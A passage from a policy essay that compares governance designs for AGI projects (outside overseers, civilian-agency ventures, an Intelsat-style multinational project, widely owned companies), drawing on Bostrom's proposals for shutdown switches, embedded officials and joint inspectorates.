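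A second argument, from Bostrom, is that the law protects property more strongly than international agreements, because the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreigners, for what it takes. Britain helped develop the atomic bomb under a wartime agreement that promised full cooperation after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. However, one of Bostrom's own examples shows the weakness of property protection. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, and the Supreme Court awarded compensation only in 1980. Bostrom cites this as a broken treaty, but the justices decided the case under the same constitutional clause that is supposed to protect an AGI project's shareholders. Even if shareholders were compensated within a year, the money would not give them back control of the AGI.

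Seizure is a plausible risk. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that such a weapon should not be left to "oligarchs". Bostrom suggests an additional defence in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them coded messages. If nine countries took part and the centres needed messages from at least four, any six countries could shut the centres down by withholding theirs, but no smaller group could.

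The government can also control a company by milder means than seizure. Bostrom describes how it directs defence contractors by being their main customer, setting security rules and stationing officials in their factories. A widely owned company could in practice become a government AGI project without a change of ownership. An executive whose shares carry a thousand votes each might also be the person an overseer should worry about.

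### How the designs compare

| | Outside overseer | Civilian-agency venture | Project modelled on Intelsat | Widely owned company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of creation | One act of Congress, then hiring and clearances | New powers and new data centres, so probably years | Slowest, since several countries must agree | Fastest, since most of it exists |
| Access | Whatever the law lists | Good for agency officials, partial for outside scientists | Good for member governments if the treaty guarantees it | Poor for ordinary shareholders, better for embedded officials |
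| Power to stop | Only if the law grants a veto | Agency officials, and so the president | Founders' shutdown switches, since the United States can block any vote | The host government, and foreign governments if they hold switches |
| Resistance to one leader | Weak if the president can dismiss members, stronger in Congress | Weak | Strongest, if the switches work | Moderate, since company and government can resist each other |
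| Political feasibility | Uncertain | Low while the White House prefers voluntary promises | Low without a crisis | Highest, though binding promises against seizure would be hard to get |

Any of the three arrangements could include an outside overseer. The civilian-agency venture needs one most, because the officials who supervised the work would also be responsible for its success. In the act that created the isolated data centres, Congress could also give an outside body the right to enter them.

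The widely owned company is the easiest to combine with an overseer. Bostrom suggests embedded officials or an oversight board, because a fast-moving technology needs people who can exercise judgement on the spot. Six companies have already accepted outside evaluation under the White House accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Congress could make this evaluation mandatory and require the evaluators to report to a public body as well as to the company. Such a law would cover a company working for the military, but not a laboratory the military built for itself.

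The most useful addition to the multinational project would be a joint inspectorate, with staff from several member countries, that could enter every data centre. A founding government would need to know what was happening inside an American data centre to decide whether to use its shutdown switch, and it would be unwise to rely on the US government for that information. American officials would probably resist giving foreigners that much access, but they might accept it more readily if American inspectors had the same right abroad.
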